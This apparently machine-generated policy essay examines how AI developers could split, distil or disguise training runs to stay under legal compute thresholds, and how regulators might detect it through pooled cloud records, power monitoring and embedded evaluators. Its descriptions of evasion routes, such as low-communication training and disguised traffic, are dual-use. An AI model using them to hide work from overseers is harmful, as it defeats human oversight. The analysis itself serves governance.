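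Earlier American rules left developers more room to split up training. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold, so Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it with a second batch of compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that exceeded 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as not counting the fine-tuning of smaller models at all.

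Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose this level because published scaling laws suggest that about 14 percent more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. The exemption would spare regulators from tracking huge numbers of minor modifications. But a developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then add 14 percent and reach 1.13 × 10²⁶ without the addition counting toward the legal threshold. California and New York avoid this problem by counting all fine-tuning.

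### One model trained at several sites

A developer can spread one training run across several data centers. Each center processes part of the data, and the centers regularly exchange parameter updates so that they all train the same model. The EU, California and New York would all count this as one model, because none of their definitions mentions where the computing takes place.

The Vienna Document counts only troops inside its zone of application. New York's law also has a territorial limit, covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but its definition doesn't exclude a covered model's computing operations performed elsewhere, such as in Texas or Norway.

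The answer is less certain if the sites train separate sets of parameters. Suppose each of two sites trains its own model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then merges the models by averaging their parameters. Both runs contributed to the merged model, so 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems the natural count. But the American texts refer to "the original training run" in the singular and don't explain how to count compute for a model that has two.

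The developer might instead keep both models and add software that sends each question to whichever is better at answering it. Users would see one product, but it would run on two sets of parameters, each trained below the threshold. California defines an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to argue that the combination is one model. That argument is harder to make under the EU AI Act, which distinguishes a model from the system built around it. This arrangement is more like splitting a military exercise than a pause between training stages is, because its parts remain separate.

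### A new model built from an existing one

The simplest way to build on an existing model is to copy its parameters and continue training. California and New York count both the original run and the additional training toward the new model's total. The EU very likely does too, because all of this computing went into the new model's parameters.

Developers can also expand a model by copying its parameters into a larger one and training the new parts. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They think the EU would probably add the compute used for the original model to the compute used for the expansion. Expansion plausibly qualifies as a "material modification" under the American laws, though neither law mentions it.

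Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), is harder to classify. The student need not inherit the teacher's parameters, but it benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. The EU recital covers the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but neither the Act nor the recital mentions the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

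New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, which could include a student trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The March 2026 amendment removed this provision, according to Cooley. A developer can now train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it in-house and release a student trained with 8 × 10²⁵. The student would not itself be a frontier model under New York's or California's definition.

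The company would still have some duties. California counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, even one it doesn't release, so the unreleased teacher would bring the company under the law. If its revenue is high enough, it would also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But it would not have to publish the report that California requires before the release of a frontier model. If the teacher was also below 10²⁶, neither model would trigger any duties.

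The amount of compute that distillation saves is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and suggest lowering the thresholds by the same factor for models built this way. Some of their examples compare only the sizes of the student and teacher models, which doesn't establish that the two are equally capable. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. That is a factor of 2.5, which would justify lowering the US threshold to 4 × 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁵.

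A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer the finished model gives. None of the three laws counts the compute used for answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. But this makes every answer much more expensive, so it is an unattractive way to keep a product with many users below a threshold.

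### Work by other companies

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its parameters, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model under California law. But the law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used or intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. Neither company did so on its own, and on the more natural reading neither is a frontier developer.

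A regulator could reply that the second company used all 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, since it built on the results of the first run, and the text does not rule this out. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. Another law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says that companies that only use or host another developer's model, or build applications on it, are not frontier developers.

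The European Commission's guidelines use a different test. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the example were one-tenth the size, the second company would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the original 9 × 10²⁴. The total would exceed the EU threshold, but the second company would not become a provider under this test because its addition is only 22 percent of the original compute.

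A similar gap could arise if two subsidiaries of one corporation split a training run. California's law defines affiliates but mentions them only in the calculation of revenue, so a company could argue that the legislature chose not to combine affiliates' compute. The state's best answer would be that the parent company "initiated the training" and intended to use the combined compute, whichever subsidiary ran the machines. That argument would also apply to a developer that hires a contractor to carry out one stage.

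New York's bill is clearer because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries following a common plan would fit that description, and so might two independent companies that had agreed to divide a training run. A company that downloads a published model and improves it probably would not, since it shares no plan with the original developer.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

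### Troops and operations

The Vienna Document counts only troops in the field at the same time and under one command, so it does not add soldiers who have gone home to those who arrive later. Training compute, however, adds up over time because the effects of earlier training remain in the model's parameters. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds another 8 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁶.

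The purpose of a training run also limits what a developer can gain by splitting it. An army can train the same number of soldiers in five separate exercises, although they get less practice fighting together, but five models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶. To get that one model, the developer has to combine the work in a single set of parameters, and the law can attribute all of it to that model without establishing who gave the orders.

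This makes compute thresholds harder to avoid by simple splitting than the Vienna Document's thresholds. The argument is strongest when the same parameters pass from one stage or site to the next. It is weaker for a product that combines several models, and weaker still for distillation, in which a model benefits from computing that was never used to update its own parameters.

Developers may already combine these methods. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models came partly from further training and distillation based on a larger model, Mythos 5. If he is right, the Opus model's training compute depends on how much of the work on Mythos 5 one counts.

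A rule for derived models needs a narrow test for which earlier models' compute to count, such as whether the developer deliberately trained the new model on a particular teacher model's outputs. Counting every model that influenced the new one would be too broad. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost any new model would inherit some of their training compute. The Vienna Document's rule would be too broad in the same way if units with any common superior counted as being under a single command.

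California's definition of a frontier developer shares part of the difficulty of the single-command rule. The law totals the operations used for each model, but the duties depend on how many of those operations one person used. If two companies share the work, a regulator may have to establish who planned it, much as NATO had to ask who commanded the troops in Zapad and Ladoga.

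## Whether regulators could detect a divided training run

American banks must report large cash deposits to the government. The threshold is $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Some customers split a large sum into several smaller deposits to avoid the report, which lawyers call structuring. AI researchers have borrowed the word, and use "compute structuring" to mean dividing or altering computing work to avoid a compute threshold.

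### An offense in itself

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a cash transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report, regardless of where the money came from. The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of a man who does $12,000 of remodeling work and asks for three payments of $4,000 to avoid reporting the cash. He and his customer could both face charges, even though the work was lawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

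The offense depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is the day's takings commits no crime, but one who holds back $2,000 of an $11,000 day to avoid the report does. The Vienna Document has no such rule, so a state that genuinely separates its commands complies even if its only aim is to keep observers away.

California's AI law has no structuring offense either, and neither do the sections on duties and penalties in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the bans apply only to frontier developers and don't expressly cover statements about training compute.

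This gap has a limited effect because both laws already add the stages of a run together. A developer whose combined stages cross the threshold breaks the ordinary rules if it fails to publish the required report, whatever its motive. A structuring offense would matter more where the laws don't clearly add the work together, as with distillation or a run shared between two companies. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer divided the work to avoid the law rather than to save money.

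As a remedy, the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, whatever the developer's motive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests using this power on models whose developers may not have complied.

### Adding up the jobs

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud providers, which rent computing to AI developers, keep records that would reveal compute structuring. Their method depends on five assumptions.

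| Assumption | Their reason or reservation |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run | The equipment is too expensive for others |
| Providers can measure each job without seeing the customer's code or data | They already collect most of the measurements |
| Providers can identify their customers | They already hold names, billing details and internet addresses |
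| Providers may share records of large jobs with one another or a regulator | This happens only in part, and a full system needs cooperation between governments |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Runs typically take about 100 days |

The provider first asks the customer whether a job is training. If the customer says no, the provider checks the total number of operations, the number per second and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies the job as training if all three are high and as "potentially training" if only one or two are, and it keeps a record in either case. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a cutoff of 10²⁴ for the total, so that the provider can still detect much smaller pieces of a divided run.

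The records of each customer's jobs then go into one pool, and a regulator adds up the operations. The regulator combines jobs that run in succession, jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. Suppose a developer runs three jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations in succession at three cloud companies. Each company sees a job well below 10²⁶, but the regulator sees a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and orders an inspection.

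The method also flags customers whose jobs together run fast enough to produce a frontier model within three or four years. A slower developer could still go undetected, but Seferis and Fist consider this safe enough because the rest of the field would have built more advanced models by the time it finished.

A high total doesn't prove a developer broke the rules. A company that trains ten unrelated models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each would reach 2 × 10²⁶, though no single model comes near the threshold. Keir Giles made the same objection to adding up every Russian exercise in September 2017. But an inspector can check whether one job started from the parameters an earlier job produced, which is a better test than the analysts of Zapad had.

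### Why detection might work, and when it would fail

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can add to its activity but not reduce it. A developer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like something else, but the training still needs the same number of operations.

Jobs that train one model in parallel also have to exchange updates. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, so every full exchange moves about that much data. In experiments with small models, researchers have cut communication by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold cut would leave a large and regular flow of data between the parts of a frontier run. Training normally requires almost no contact with the outside world, so this flow would look suspicious.

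Seferis and Fist concede that if the parts of a model can train while hardly communicating, the regulator sees several separate jobs and has no sign that they belong together. Nobody had shown that this works for frontier models, and Seferis and Fist recommend that governments follow the research closely. If the research succeeds, regulators may need chips that can certify their own work.

Seferis and Fist argue that the method could work, but they did not test it with a cloud provider, and they note that the public data on cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. If all five assumptions hold, the phrase *likely feasible* in their title fairly describes what they establish.

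*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points to a further dependency. Each provider must reliably recognize training on its own machines, and the defense fails if customers can disguise it. Seferis and Fist would flag doubtful jobs anyway, since they prefer unnecessary inspections to a missed training run. This could lead to many inspections. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10²⁴ operations for every trillion tokens it processes, so a large chatbot service would trigger the flag repeatedly without training anything.

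### Owners, borders and small sites

Some developers own their data centers, so no outside provider keeps records of their work. Meta, for example, announced the purchase of 350,000 advanced AI chips. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. Regulators would then be checking the company's claims against its own records, as if they had asked the Russian General Staff to confirm the defense ministry's figures.

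A regulator could measure such a site's electricity use instead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data center's power consumption. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But a regulator also needs to know how large a run is, and a power meter at one site can't show whether the same model is training at another.

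Borders complicate enforcement even when developers rent computing. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers submit records from their cloud providers as proof of compliance. This would mostly help honest developers, because a dishonest one could leave out a provider.

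The United States has come close to requiring cloud companies to identify such customers. While in force, Executive Order 14110 required them to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down their training, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that parallel splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and that work on identifying customers and monitoring jobs is advancing too slowly.

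In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) warns that developers may spread training over many small sites to evade monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

To find a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a regulator needs to watch only the few who can afford one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scholar named Mueller, who considers it unrealistic to govern computing in general because a government would need total control over distributed computing. This overstates the difficulty at today's thresholds, but the objection will become stronger if developers learn to train frontier models without large data centers.

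### Declared amounts and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways of evading the EU threshold, which need different checks. A developer can report a model but understate its compute, or it can fail to report the model at all.

A regulator can check a declared amount of training compute by comparing two estimates. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The other is based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Energy consumption can provide a third estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the results as evidence of non-compliance.

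However, calculations made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so the check is weakest close to the threshold. A developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9 × 10²⁴ would have hidden a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, and the discrepancy could pass for a measurement error. The developer also supplies the inputs, and if it falsifies them consistently, comparing the calculations will not expose the fraud.

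To find an undeclared training run, a regulator first has to know which computing clusters could host one. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters using public announcements, chip sales, energy data and satellite images, although such a map would show only who could have trained a large model, not who did. Executive Order 14110 took a step toward such a map by requiring companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

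Understating a run's compute is the equivalent of underreporting troops, as when Russia declared 2,500 soldiers at three ranges where Igor Sutyagin counted more than 7,000. A divided run is harder to classify. The developer may describe every part correctly, so comparing calculations will reveal no error. Or each part may be too small to require a report, which leaves the whole run undeclared even though its parts run openly at several cloud companies. The regulator then has to connect the parts, which is the purpose of Seferis and Fist's pooled records.

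EU law also gives regulators access to training records. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute, training time and energy they used, even for models below the systemic-risk threshold, and hand over the documents on request. The Vienna Document gave other governments no comparable right to see the planning documents for an exercise of 8,000 troops.

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's compute from its test scores. This might justify a closer look at a model that scores far higher than expected for its declared compute. But a high score would be poor evidence of a breach, since better algorithms can also raise scores.

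### Why a company is easier to check than an army

Other governments could not fine Russia over Zapad, search its headquarters or question its officers. Russia decided which documents to release, and the orders that would have shown who commanded the troops never became public. A company has much less control over what others learn. Its engineers change jobs, its auditors examine its spending, and its suppliers of chips and electricity keep their own records. In a lawsuit, a court can order it to produce the messages in which managers planned a training run.

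Most companies also want to sell their models, so customers and competitors can test the product and ask how a supposedly small run produced it. A military exercise may leave no product for outsiders to test.

Staff may be the best source, because they can explain why the company divided the work. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation. An engineer who only schedules training jobs may not qualify, though the law leaves California's general whistleblower protections in place.

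The fines are a weaker deterrent. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, so California's maximum fine would add 1 percent to the cost. These penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with less than $500 million in annual revenue could conceal a run without risking them.

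But developers have little to gain from dividing a training run. Crossing the American thresholds mainly obliges them to publish information and report incidents, and many already publish it voluntarily. Dividing a run could slow training, make the model worse and, if discovered, cause an expensive scandal. Russia had more at stake, since an accurate declaration might have meant shrinking or canceling an exercise. Developers would have more reason to divide runs if crossing a threshold gave a government the power to block a model.

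Seferis and Fist cite no documented case of a developer dividing a run to stay below a threshold, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes the likelihood of an attempt as uncertain. Compute structuring is therefore still a hypothetical danger in this research, whereas governments have argued over actual exercises since 2009. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because California's threshold has been in force for less than a year and a developer that succeeded would not have disclosed it.

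Regulators lose most of the advantages they have in checking a company if its government protects it. Foreign regulators can't compel a state laboratory's suppliers to hand over their records, and its staff may have nowhere safe to report violations. A dispute over such a laboratory's training runs could closely resemble the one over Zapad.

### Duties that follow the developer

A law can avoid much of the difficulty of detecting divided runs by attaching duties to the company instead of the training run. If the duties depend on revenue, research spending or the total computing a company does in a year, splitting a run does not change them. The company could try to split itself, but a law can count affiliates together, as the revenue tests in California and New York already do. The drawback is that a company-wide test may also cover firms that train only small models.

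The two states' laws would partly help regulators detect a divided run. Large developers must have a safety framework that covers all their frontier models, but the laws apply to a company only once it starts training such a model. New York also requires large frontier developers to file an ownership statement and renew it at least every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which could help the state connect companies that share a run.

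*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while enabling the state to check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs stronger means of evaluation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation based on five principles, one of which is that every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that these evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that refuses could endanger the public.

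An evaluator who reads the same plans as the staff could notice that two training jobs belong to one project. A foreign officer posted to the Russian General Staff in September 2009 could similarly have learned whether Zapad and Ladoga had a common commander. But an evaluator would need to see computing records as well as safety practices and risk controls to uncover a divided run. An evaluator at a single company might also miss the part of a run that another company carried out.

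Detection depends heavily on who chooses the evaluators. Belarus picked the four neighbors that could observe Zapad-2009, and a company that picks its own evaluator has a similar advantage. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also use a rating and assignment system to keep developers from seeking out the most lenient one.

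Amodei's other principles could make evasion more tempting. He wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, and he wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. A developer that expects the government to block its run has far more reason to hide it than one that only has to publish a report. Embedded evaluators would therefore matter most under the stricter law he proposes.

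That law is not imminent. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.
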